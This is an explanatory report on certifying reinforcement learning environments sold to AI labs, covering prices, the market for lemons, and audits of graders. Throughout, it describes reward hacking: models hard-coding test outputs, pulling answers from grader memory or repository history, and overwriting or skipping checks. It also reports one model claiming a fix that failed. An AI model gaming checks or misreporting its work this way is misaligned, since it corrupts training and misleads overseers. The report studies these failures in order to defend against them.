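# Independent certification of reinforcement learning environments sold to AI labs

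## What AI labs buy and why they cannot see its quality

A reinforcement learning environment is software in which an AI model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Companies that develop AI models, known as labs, build some environments themselves and buy others from outside vendors. Training uses the scores from an environment to adjust the model, so a scoring program that rewards bad work produces a worse model, and buyers often discover the fault only after training has begun. Buyers of safes and bonds have a similar problem and rely on outside inspectors, testing laboratories for safes and rating agencies for bonds. Whether an independent certifier could do the same for labs depends largely on how the environments work.

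### How a model trains in an environment

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scored trial and error. The environment determines what the model can do (run a command, click a button, open a file) and what happens when it does. A task consists of one instruction to the model and a grader. The grader is a program, or sometimes a second AI model, that turns an attempt into a reward, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. After a batch of rollouts, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the behavior in high-scoring rollouts more likely.

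In one real example from a public collection of coding tasks, a Python library stops with an error because it does not allow forward slashes in variable names. The environment contains the library's code from before the bug was fixed, along with an operating system and tools for editing files and running commands. The model's task is to remove the error without changing the tests. When the model ends its attempt, the grader runs a suite of tests on the altered code and gives a reward if they pass.

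*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the makers of one such collection, SWE-rebench, check that a task is fit for use. They run the tests on the broken code, then again after applying the reference solution, which is the repair made by the library's own programmers. At least one test must fail the first time, every test that failed must then pass, and no test that passed may then fail. Of 450,000 candidate code changes, 21,336 became tasks after passing this check and the filters before it. The check shows that the grader accepts one right answer and rejects one wrong one, the unchanged code, but it doesn't show how the grader handles the other wrong answers a model might submit.

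That gap is harmful because of how training scores rollouts. Suppose a lab runs 64 rollouts of the slash task and two of them pass. A common family of algorithms compares each rollout with the average of its group, here 2/64 or about 0.03, so a passing rollout counts for about +0.97 and a failing one for about −0.03 (before any rescaling). If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. This is why several people Barber and Denain interviewed for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation, want at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Now suppose one of the two successes is a proper repair and the other is code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Both count for about +0.97, so training reinforces the trick as much as the skill, and the trick may well work on the next task too.

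Reward hacking is when a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. The grader's error in such a case is called a false accept, while a false reject is when the grader rejects a correct answer. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One researcher warned them that a model may search for the solution or open later versions of the repository that already contain the fix.

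### Who sells, and for how much

Barber and Denain spoke with nine people and received written answers from nine more. The respondents work at environment start-ups, the leading labs, and newer, smaller labs. Their answers are anonymous and some of them sell environments, so the prices they gave are rough estimates.

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 specialised start-ups in January 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to supply mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments as well. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies' advantage is that they can staff a large project quickly. Labs also have their own teams, and makers of business software probably help build environments around their own products.

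| What the lab pays for | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | around $300,000 (one interviewee) | Barber and Denain |
| One task | mostly $200 to $2,000; $20,000 is rare | Barber and Denain |
| One contract | often six to seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive instead of non-exclusive sale | roughly 4 to 5 times the price | Barber and Denain |

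A lab pays for the computing used to train on a task as well as for the task itself. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) puts the computing cost at $2,400 per task. This assumes that 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $480 at $15 per million tokens, and that a lab uses each task five times. The figure was a forecast, made in August 2025 for a year ahead, though Barber and Denain repeat it as an estimate of what labs spend. In the three writers' experience, rollouts at that time ran to about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 over the task's whole life. The $15 is the retail price of xAI's model Grok 4, and it measures a lab's cost only if the lab could have sold the same computing time to customers. At $1 a rollout instead of $7.50, the $2,400 falls to $320. The three also wrote the paper for Mechanize, a vendor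 of carefully built tasks, to argue that labs should pay more per task. Even by the low figures, a lab that buys a cheap, bad task for $400 can lose about as much again in computing, in addition to the harm to the model.

Outsiders can only estimate total spending. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by Wing VC, an investor in the sector, estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year and that this will grow three to five times into 2026.

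Reports from the second half of 2026 give company totals instead of task prices, and all point to growth. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, claims annualized revenue in the mid-eight figures and four of the top five closed-source American labs as customers. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a smaller firm that simulates whole workplaces. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Mercor bought the environment maker Deeptune in July and put its own recurring revenue at $2 billion a year. *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (CNA, 2026) reports that Mercor's valuation had doubled in about a year. However, Mercor's numbers cover its whole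 business, much of which is supplying human experts.

Kourabi and Patel write that most start-ups keep their environments closed and provide them under exclusive contracts. A lab can therefore rarely ask another lab how a product performed.

### What shows before purchase and what does not

Before signing a contract, a lab can watch a demonstration, open some sample tasks and run its own model on them to get a pass rate. A demonstration exposes a copied website with dead buttons, and a pass rate of 0 or 100 per cent exposes tasks from which the model cannot learn. But if the pass rate is 5 per cent, the lab cannot tell from that figure whether the successful rollouts solved the task or cheated.

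Auriel Wright, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models and writes as Auriel W, complains bluntly from the buyer's side that vendors pitch what amounts to broken software, which throws random errors and crashes under minimal load. In one of her examples, a simulated customer database returns records that are minutes out of date when the system is busy. The model acts sensibly on what it sees, but the grader penalizes it, and training steers it away from the correct procedure. A demonstration with a single user would not trigger this fault. In another example, the grader gives a reward whenever a support ticket changes from open to resolved, so the model learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. Her rule of thumb is that if an environment has a failure rate above 5 per cent, the lab should repair it before changing the model.

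The slash task comes from another of Auriel's posts, *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, which prints the record of a rollout that ran to 185 messages and cost 42 cents. The model wrote its own tests, its code passed them, and it reported in its closing summary that the error was gone, but the code failed the reference tests. A grader that relied on the model's own tests instead of these good ones would have given full reward. Auriel also recalls a 2025 case in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught a leading model tracing through the running program to find the correct answer in the grader's memory and returning it, which is scored as a pass overall.

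Her remedy is to read rollouts, and ten of them take her around 90 minutes. At that pace, reading one round of 64 rollouts on each of 1,000 tasks would take 9,600 hours, about five years of one person's working time. A lab therefore reads only a sample, which is likely to miss rare tricks. If a model stumbles on a trick once in 1,000 rollouts, a trial of 100 rollouts has less than a one in ten chance of showing it. Training on 1,000 tasks that share the weakness would turn it up about 64 times in the first round alone, and the algorithm makes the trick more frequent each time the model finds it. Some false accepts therefore appear only under training, because the grader's error was there from the start but nothing had yet pushed the model towards it.

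A lab can sometimes read a grader's full text and still miss the fault. Auriel's *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job* contrasts two lists of criteria for a legal contract. The first checks whether the document exists, has the expected sections and falls within a word count. The second covers whether the indemnification clause limits liability appropriately and whether the governing law suits the jurisdiction. An engineer can confirm that either list runs without error, but it takes a lawyer to see that the first rewards worthless contracts.

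Wright offers opinion and examples but doesn't count how many products fail. A lab researcher made a similar claim to Barber and Denain, saying there is "a large amount of useless bad environments out there". The share of bad ones remains unknown.

### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described the general problem using the market for used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") and buyers do not. Suppose a sound task is worth $2,000 to a lab and costs $1,400 to make, while a weak one is worth $400 and costs $200. If half of the tasks on offer are sound and the lab cannot tell which, it will pay at most the average value, $1,200. Makers of sound tasks would lose $200 on each sale at that price, so they stop making them or leave the market. Once the lab realises that only weak tasks remain, it offers no more than $400. Buyer and seller together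 lose the $600 of value that each sale of a sound task would have created. If weak tasks damage the model and so have negative value, the lab's opening offer is even lower.

The real market has not collapsed in this way, and two things make collapse less likely. Contracts often run by the quarter, so a vendor that ruins a training run can lose the next order. Vendors also have less of a knowledge advantage than car dealers do. A vendor knows how much effort it put into attacking its own graders, which one founder said takes "many many iterations", but it often cannot see how the lab uses the product. After training, the lab may know the product's faults better than the vendor does. But a vendor's record goes out of date quickly. Halluminate's chief executive told Shao that the complexity of its environments has to double roughly every six to eight months to stay useful, so last year's good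 product is weak evidence about this year's. The milder version of Akerlof's argument seems right here: careful vendors have trouble getting paid for care that buyers cannot see, so they supply too little of it.

### What a certifier would add

A certifier is a third party that inspects a product and tells buyers about its quality. For an environment, it might report how many tasks out of 100 let an attacker with stated resources get the grader to accept a wrong answer.

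Vendors already check their own work, and Barber and Denain note that quality assurance is part of what buyers pay the large data companies for. But those inspectors answer to the seller, so the buyer learns only what the seller chooses to pass on. A warranty is a promise to pay or repair if a fault turns up. It shifts the loss to the vendor and may signal confidence, but it works only if both sides can recognise the fault afterwards, and a refund on a $400 task does not cover the computing bill or repair the damaged model. Unlike a regulator, a certifier cannot forbid a sale, and a lab that distrusts the certificate can ignore it and buy anyway.

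In their account of the trade, Barber and Denain mention no independent body that certifies environments. This is weak evidence that none exists, since they did not set out to look for one and the trade changes fast. The closest thing Kourabi and Patel describe is Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, which publishes environments openly. Anyone can inspect them, but publication does not guarantee that they have been inspected.

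A new certifier would also have to look hard for experts without a stake in the outcome. Halluminate's chief executive says individual researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta invested in its latest round. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists insiders from the same three companies among the backers of another vendor.

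## What an auditor could check, and how accurately

A single quality grade for an environment would combine seven separate claims. An auditor can settle some by reading a task or running the software, but others depend on the model the buyer wants to train.

| Claim | What can settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The environment builds and runs the same way each time | Execution, repeated | Faults that appear only under a lab's full load |
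| The task is solvable | Execution of the reference solution, plus expert reading | Whether the instruction alone tells a model enough |
| The grader makes few false accepts | Execution of wrong answers | Wrong answers that nobody tried |
| The grader makes few false rejects | Expert reading, plus execution of other right answers | Right answers that nobody thought of |
| The difficulty suits the model | Execution with the buyer's own model | The next version of that model |
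| No answers leak | Reading of files and network rules, plus execution of searches | What a model remembers from earlier training |
| Training on it improves the model elsewhere | Only a training run | Other models and other training methods |

### The easier claims and the hardest one

The easiest claim to check is that an environment builds and runs. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), many makers of coding environments already run what they generate in isolated containers and discard whatever crashes or times out. Repeated runs matter most when the grader is an AI model, because its verdict might change between runs. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of why agents fail in automatically graded environments, reports that the reward never varied in 225 replays of reference solutions across 72 environments with such graders. A grader can still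 be wrong in the same way every time. An auditor also has to run many copies at once, because repeated runs by a single user would miss faults like the one in Auriel's example, where the customer database fell behind only when the system was busy.

To check that a task can be solved, the auditor replays the reference solution. Every agent tested had failed nine of the environments audited in *ProbeAgent*, but the reference solutions passed in all nine, so the agents' failures did not prove that the tasks were impossible. A replay cannot show, however, whether someone who has only the instruction could find an answer that the grader accepts. A manual check of 20 randomly chosen environments in the same study found six with a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format, including one with a wrong answer. In some of the six, the grader required exact spacing that the instruction never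 mentioned. The six make up 30 per cent of the sample, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent.

It also matters who does the checking. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a method for generating practice websites, with an internal verifier that checks whether each task is feasible. The team that built the method then rechecked the tasks with a second analyzer, which had separately written code and a different search order, and replayed a sample themselves. In the raw environments, the internal verifier had passed 12.4% of tasks that both of these later checks found infeasible. The team's repair method reduced this to 2.3%. Because the same team ran the later checks, the results show the value of a separate test more than the value of an independent tester.

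*Gym-Anything* (2026), a system that turns ordinary software into environments, uses a second AI model to read and check them. The model is told to treat the builder as an adversary and to distrust comments, claims and unverified screenshots. Its checklist includes whether a task has two correct approaches but awards points for only one. This kind of reading is easy to repeat on thousands of tasks, but its value depends on how often the model is right.

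An auditor can find some leaks by checking the obvious routes to the answers, and can ask the vendor to close them. NIST, the American standards institute, collected cases in late 2025. Agents working on one coding benchmark (a set of tasks for comparing models) had searched the project's history and found information about its later state. Other models looked up benchmark answers online, and when the evaluator blocked one website that hosted many of them, performance fell by about 15%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped another benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the project's history.

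Nobody can stop a model from recalling its training data in the same way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question three models about each task in a public benchmark, over 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Models are less likely to have memorized an unpublished environment, but a certifier can check this only for models it can access. The same limit applies to measuring difficulty. A certifier can publish pass rates for well-known models, but a lab can already learn more by running its own unreleased model on a few sample tasks.

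Buyers care most about the last claim in the table, and a model's score inside the environment is poor evidence for it. Microsoft's *The durable asset is the loop you own. OpenEnv is its protocol* describes a training method that also teaches the model to predict how the environment will respond. Reward during training was almost the same with and without the method, but the success rate on unseen terminal tasks roughly doubled with it. Because models can learn very different amounts from the same environment, a certificate of "training value" would describe only one model trained in one way.

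It's also unclear how much a weak grader harms training. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) makes no claim about this and cites mixed evidence. One experiment, with its analysis fixed in advance, found a difference of only 0.20 points on unseen problems between training with leaky tests and training with sound ones. Another project strengthened the tests in three training sets and reported gains. The paper also cites research in which reward hacking learned in production coding environments spread to wider misbehavior. A certifier can therefore measure false accepts much more reliably than it can predict how much they will harm training.

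### An audit for false accepts, step by step

Rajan's main audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 bug repairs in Python projects. Labs mostly use the benchmark to compare models, but its tasks have the same form as the slash task. The audit has four steps.

1. An attacker, here the model Claude Sonnet 4, receives the bug report, the tests that a repair must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labelled as the answer it must not give. It proposes up to three patches (changes to the code) that should pass without solving the problem, and rates its confidence in each.
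2. The auditor runs every patch rated 7 out of 10 or higher in the task's own container. Of 127 such patches, 25 passed, and they covered 14 of the 49 tasks.
3. A program compares the text of each passing patch with the reference solution, ignoring spacing and comments. Five patches turned out to be the reference solution.
4. For the other 20, a second model writes a short script that feeds 6 to 12 inputs to the changed code. The script runs twice on the reference solution, to weed out inputs whose results vary by themselves, and once on each patch. Eighteen patches behaved differently from the reference on at least one input and two did not.

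Some of the 18 detected the test's own data and worked correctly only on it, while others fixed only part of the fault. Rajan calls a task hackable if at least one passing patch behaves differently from the reference solution. By that definition, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. An auditor who stopped after the second step would have reported 14 (28.6%), wrongly including three tasks whose graders were sound.

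Such mistakes are easy to make because many bug repairs are short, and the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. When Rajan withheld the reference solution from a newer attacker, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) still matched that solution, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the attacker could see the solution it had to avoid. Memorization may explain some of these matches. OpenAI shows that GPT-5.2 could reproduce the exact repair for a Django login function from a short hint, and that task is also in Rajan's sample.

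Even 22.4% depends on what counts as a wrong answer. A patch that differs from the reference on some obscure input may be a perfectly good alternative. Rajan therefore reports the result under stricter rules as well:

| A task counts if a patch passes the tests and ... | Tasks out of 49 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| (no further condition) | 14 | 28.6% |
| behaves differently from the reference on any input tried | 11 | 22.4% |
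| a person who read it judged it a hack | 8 | 16.3% |
| behaves differently on an input that the bug report describes | 4 | 8.2% |

The strictest rule is the easiest to defend in a dispute between vendor and lab, because the dispute can be resolved by checking the vendor's own task description. But when the bug report gives no example other than the test's data, the rule misses patches that work only on that data. A certifier would do better to publish the last two figures and name the attacker, because a stronger attacker finds many more hackable tasks.

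The sample is also small. Even if the 49 tasks had been drawn at random, 11 hits would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 13 to 36 per cent. They were instead taken from the start of the list and come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. None of this measures the closed environments that vendors sell, and Rajan's survey of earlier work includes no comparable public figure for them.

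Rajan tried the same attack on R2E-Gym, a public set built for training, and reported that between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks were hackable. The attacker got patches past the tests on four tasks, but on two of them its declared strategy matched the reference, and nobody could test the code afterward because the run had kept only excerpts of the attacker's files. A certifier that expects vendors to dispute its findings has to keep every exploit in full.

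An auditor can also look for false accepts by giving a grader answers that are known to be wrong. For tasks in which the model submits data instead of code, Rajan took the reference solution's output and spoiled it by scaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or deleting values. The graders for 35 of 40 scientific tasks rejected every clearly wrong output, and the other five accepted at least one. One of those five checked so little of each table that it gave full reward when the most important values were missing. Attacking models had beaten none of the five. Such models look for shortcuts, whereas spoiled outputs show where a grader's tolerance is too wide or where it ignores part of the answer. The method needs no AI model, so an auditor can repeat it exactly.

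Public results are a weak check on an audit, because tasks that an attacker can pass are often easy enough for anyone to pass. Rajan used 134 submissions to the benchmark to test whether models pass hackable tasks more often than sound ones. They passed the 14 tasks flagged before the comparison with the reference solution more often than other tasks of the same difficulty, by 14.1 percentage points. But flags placed at random produced a gap that large 8% of the time, and the gap shrank to 7.6 points once Rajan removed the three tasks that had been wrongly flagged.

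### When models review the evidence

Running a patch alongside a reference solution can reveal differences in behavior, but someone then has to decide which differences matter. Rajan's audit of real training data shows how much that decision can affect the result. The audit used rollouts from SWE-smith, a public training set. SWE-smith's developers kept these rollouts because the final patch passed the tests, then used them to train a coding model. Of the 873 patches Rajan ran, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the task description mentions.

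Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169 under a written set of rules. It judged 60 to be wrong repairs, 91 harmless differences such as ordering or formatting, and 18 unclear. That puts the share of bad work that the tests had rewarded at 6.9%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewing without seeing the first verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 more as wrong. The rate is 10.5% if one reviewer's objection is enough and 6.4% if both must object.

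No person labelled any of these cases. In the first audit, a person read and labelled the 25 passing patches, and the labels matched the executed comparison on all 20 patches it tested. In the training-data audit, models from one company wrote the test inputs and did all the reviewing, so they may share blind spots. A certifier could reduce this problem cheaply by having engineers label a random sample and publishing how often the models disagreed with them.

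The reference solution can also be at fault. In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained model's patch followed the task description more closely than the reference did. An auditor who counts every departure from the reference as an error would penalize a grader for accepting the better answer.

### Repairs need the same checks

A vendor that receives a bad report will want to repair the grader and have the certifier check it again. For a coding task, the repair usually means adding a test that the exploit fails. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests and ran each on the reference solution before accepting it. The reference solution failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%), because the tests contained ordinary programming mistakes, such as a wrong import or a check that reversed what the function is meant to do. If a vendor had added one of these faulty tests without checking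 it, the grader would have rejected the reference solution and the task would have become impossible to solve.

The reference solution must pass the new test, and the exploit must fail it. In Rajan's procedure, an AI judge first decided by reading whether the new test blocked the exploit, and Rajan then ran the tests to check the judge's answers. Among tests that had passed the check on the reference solution, there were 42 cases where the judge said the exploit was blocked and execution could decide. The judge was wrong in 16 of them (38%), where the exploit passed the new test and the grader was as weak as before. In the run without the check on the reference solution, the judge declared seven of eight hackable tasks repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

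The first version of Rajan's paper, from June 2026, relied on the judge and reported that nine of 11 tasks had been repaired. It also reported a hackability rate of 28.6%. The later execution checks exposed two faults in Rajan's software, neither of which had produced an error message. Some repair runs had targeted the wrong exploits because another run had overwritten the exploit file. A second program had applied only the parts of a patch that fitted, then run the tests on the incomplete result. An independent certifier could make the same mistakes and would have less reason than a researcher to publish a correction.

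Repair works much better when the code is run to check both that the reference solution passes a test and that the wrong patch fails it. Of 324 wrong patches that Rajan eventually confirmed in the SWE-smith data, 290 now have such a test. A certifier could reasonably demand both results for every repair and disregard a model's opinion where running the code can settle the question.

### Finding false rejects

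The double check covers only one correct answer, the reference solution, which passes almost by definition. It cannot show whether the grader rejects other correct answers. To find these false rejections, an auditor needs different correct solutions or a reader who can spot tests that require something the instruction doesn't specify.

OpenAI's two audits relied mainly on people reading the tasks. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. In February 2026 it audited the 138 of those 500 that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they found. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

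The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests call a new function by a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. A further 18.8% had tests for work that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three separate problems, but its description mentioned only one. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

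The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because its model kept failing them. A grader that rejects correct answers makes a task look hard, so such graders are overrepresented in that group. For the full benchmark, the result establishes only a minimum of about 82 flawed tasks out of 500, or 16%. That is still a poor result for a benchmark in which three experts had approved each task. In training, a grader of this kind gives no reward for correct fixes and full reward to a model that guesses or remembers the hidden name.

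OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement and withdrew the recommendation in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates from these results that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

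Besides false rejects, this figure includes tasks whose main fault was tests so thin that an incomplete repair passes (4.1% of tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'). Without those, about 23 to 25% remain. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post describing one person's audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%, so the two roughly agree. The outside figure is useful because OpenAI has some interest in finding fault with tests that its models fail. But OpenAI closely reviewed only the tasks that its filter had flagged, so any broken task among the other 445 went uncounted.

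The two sets of reviewers differed most over thin tests, of which the engineers counted more than twice as many. Thin tests are the fault that attack and execution detect best. To find overly strict tests, an auditor still needs people who know the field, much as a lawyer has to read the criteria for a contract. Reporting only the false accept rate would also tempt vendors to keep making their tests stricter, because the report would not show how many correct answers the tests rejected.

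### OpenEnv's plan for automatic checks

The nearest thing to a common standard for such checks is a plan within OpenEnv, an open-source project that gives environments a shared interface so that any training software can use them. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) announced in June that a committee would now run the project. Its tasks for the coming months include "auto-validation", a way to measure an environment's quality and its contribution to a model's learning. The announcement leaves the details to RFC 008, one of the project's numbered public proposals, and does not mention reward hacking among the things to be measured.

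The tool that developers can use today covers much less. Its validation command checks that the required files exist, that the environment can start in the supported ways, and that a running copy follows the interface rules, according to *CLI*, Hugging Face's guide to version 0.4.1. None of these checks tests the grader with a wrong answer, so an environment that rewarded every attempt could pass. The guide also lists no measure of an environment's quality or of what a model learns from it. RFC 008 was still a plan in the June announcement, although Microsoft reports that RFC 010, which adds the training method described above, has already been merged.

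A test for reward hacking also fits awkwardly with the project's purpose. Hugging Face writes that OpenEnv will not dictate how anyone defines rewards and leaves scoring to other software. The project could still measure how often a grader accepts wrong answers without telling vendors how to write one. But it would have to choose an attacker, a budget and a definition of a wrong answer. Rajan's figures show how much the result changes when only the definition changes.

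The technical committee would have a say in those choices. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation lists 11 members: Meta's PyTorch team, Reflection, Unsloth, Modal, Prime Intellect, Nvidia, Mercor, Fleet AI, Microsoft, Hugging Face and RadixArk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not members. Mercor and Fleet AI sell environments, so they would help decide how severely the tool tests their own products. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Reflection develop models, which makes them possible buyers and gives them a reason to press for a harder test. But they could also keep their best attacks private and leave the public check at a level that every member's environments can pass.

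## Why resistance to reward hacking depends on the attacker's budget

Even if a committee such as OpenEnv's settled what counts as a wrong answer, two tests of the same environment could give very different results, because hackability also depends on the attacker and the attack budget. Hackability, written h(E, A, B), is the share of tasks in environment E on which attacker A, with budget B, gets the grader to accept a wrong answer at least once. The attacker is usually a model instructed to cheat. The budget covers the number of attempts, the computing time, any hints about known tricks, and whether the attacker can read the grader's code.

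The claim "this environment is not hackable" is incomplete without A and B. It is true of every environment if the attacker gets no attempts. But an attacker with unlimited attempts and the grader's code can beat almost any grader that runs a fixed set of tests, by submitting a table of the tested inputs and their expected outputs. Rajan saw this happen on SWE-bench Pro V2, the repaired version of a benchmark that OpenAI had found about 30% broken. Although its maintainers had spent 404 engineer-hours on the repairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat 23 of 100 sampled tasks when given one attempt without seeing the tests and one with them in view. One of its winning programs was a table of 16 stored queries.

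### The same tasks with a stronger attacker

In Rajan's audit of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 11. Rajan then ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times with the same prompt, tasks and graders, and it hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks.

| Attacker and budget | Hackable tasks out of 49 | Stricter count: the patch goes wrong on an input that the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, one run, sees part of the reference solution | 22.4% | 8.2% |
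| Sonnet 5.5, one run, sees part of the reference solution (average of three) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, three runs pooled, sees part of the reference solution | 71.4% (35 tasks) | not reported |
| Sonnet 5.5, one run, does not see the reference solution (average of three) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Nobody read the newer attacker's patches by hand, so some may be acceptable alternatives to the reference. That can't explain the whole gap, because the stricter count rises by about the same factor with the stronger model (2.7, compared with 2.6 for the less strict count).

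The three runs agree closely on the rate but less closely on which tasks were beaten. Rajan reports 35 tasks beaten in at least one run and 29 in at least two, so 21 were beaten in all three runs, eight in two and six in only one. On average, one run beats 28 tasks and two runs together beat 33, while all three beat 35. The count is levelling off, but a vendor that ran the test once and repaired only the tasks beaten would leave about seven that the same model could beat on another try.

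A model in training does not see the reference solution, so the last row of the table best matches its situation. Even under those conditions, one run beat nearly a third of the tasks.

An attacker with a larger budget does not always find more hacks. Rajan also let Sonnet 5.5 work as an agent, for up to an hour per task, on 61 tasks that ask for scientific results. The agent was told to work out how the grader behaved and to try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests. It earned no reward on any task. A buyer would want to know whether an environment resists extra effort in this way, and a certifier can establish that only by raising the budget and checking whether the rate of successful hacks changes.

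### What the attacker can see

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger audit than Rajan's. Three leading models, which could not read the graders, looked for shortcuts in 1,860 tasks that an agent carries out by typing terminal commands. They hacked 409 tasks, or 22%, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used set. An AI judge separated the hacks from honest solutions, and the team found no false alarms when it checked the first 49 hacked environments by hand. The overall rate matches Rajan's 22.4% only by coincidence, since the tasks, the attackers and the test for a wrong answer all differ.

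Many tasks could be hacked in more than one way. One task required a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Some attackers installed empty packages under the right names, others started a dummy process with the right label, and others replaced the command that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the expected three. A vendor that blocks only the empty packages still has a hackable task.

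Zeng and colleagues therefore built a loop that attacks again after every repair:

1. The grader moves to a separate container, and only a short list of output files crosses over from the model's workspace. An attacker can then no longer swap the testing software for its own.
2. GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than those it has to defend against, reads the grader's code and gets three attempts to earn the reward by cheating.
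3. Luna also acts as the fixer. It studies the successful attack alongside some honest solutions, then changes the grader, the workspace or the list of files.
4. The repair has to survive validation. A reviewer rejects it if it drops real checks or changes the task, known honest solutions must still pass, and a fresh solver with no view of the grader must be able to complete the task.
5. An accepted repair becomes the next target. The loop stops when Luna runs out of successful attacks or after 15 rounds.

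On one task, a bug repair in the astronomy library Astropy, Luna first disabled the function that compares results. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, but Luna overwrote it from inside the submitted code. The fixer then built the comparison directly into the tests. After that, Luna made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests and ended the program early, and the fixer made another repair in response to each trick.

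The team then measured the result with stronger models that had taken no part in the loop. Claude Opus 5 made three attempts on each of 102 Terminal Bench tasks, in three versions of the environment and on three budgets:

| What Opus 5 had | Original | Grader isolated | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and an order to cheat | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| The same, plus hints about published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
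| The same as the first row, plus the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

These figures are shares of attempts. A certifier that counted tasks beaten at least once in three attempts would report 17.6% instead of 12.1%, and 71.6% instead of 63.1%. The same hardened environment can score anywhere from about 5% to 72% with the same attacking model. Extra help can even lower the rate. After isolation, hints about published exploits led Opus 5 to try old exploits that no longer worked.

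The gap is widest on KernelBench, a set of tasks in which models write faster programs for graphics chips. Opus 5 failed in all 159 attempts to hack the hardened versions when it could not read the grader, but succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could. A certificate that gave only the first result would be accurate but badly misleading, so a useful grade has to include the attack budget, as grades for safes do.

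### Weaker models preparing for stronger ones

A certifier will often have to use public models to test an environment that a lab bought for a more capable, unreleased model. The loop's results are somewhat encouraging. Luna's repairs cut Opus 5's success at hacking without hints by more than four fifths, and recorded model fees were about $1.45 a task. Opus 5 could still solve the tasks honestly about as often as before (91.2% of attempts, down from 93.1%).

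Much of the loop's benefit came from letting Luna see the grader's code. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the code from Luna, Opus 5 succeeded in 91.2% of attempts with access to the code after the loop finished, instead of 63.1%. Seeing the code partly makes up for a weaker attacker, because it may reveal flaws that would be hard to guess. Repeating the cycle of attack and repair also helped. A single repair, with validation, based on a batch of up to 15 attacks left Opus 5's success rate with access to the code at 83.3%.

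But the protection is partial, and it's weakest where a buyer might need it most. Most gains against uninformed attacks came in the first five rounds. Against informed attacks, the rate was still falling slowly at round 15, and Luna no longer reliably found what Opus 5 would find. On SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, Opus 5 still succeeded in 35.1% of attempts without hints after hardening. Cheap tasks produced in bulk probably resemble SETA more than Terminal Bench.

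Running the loop for security alone, without validation, lowered the informed success rate slightly further, to 57.5%, but honest solving dropped to 71.2% because the repairs had started to reject right answers. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the hardened environments, so nobody knows how much of the benefit carries over to training.

### What a clean audit proves

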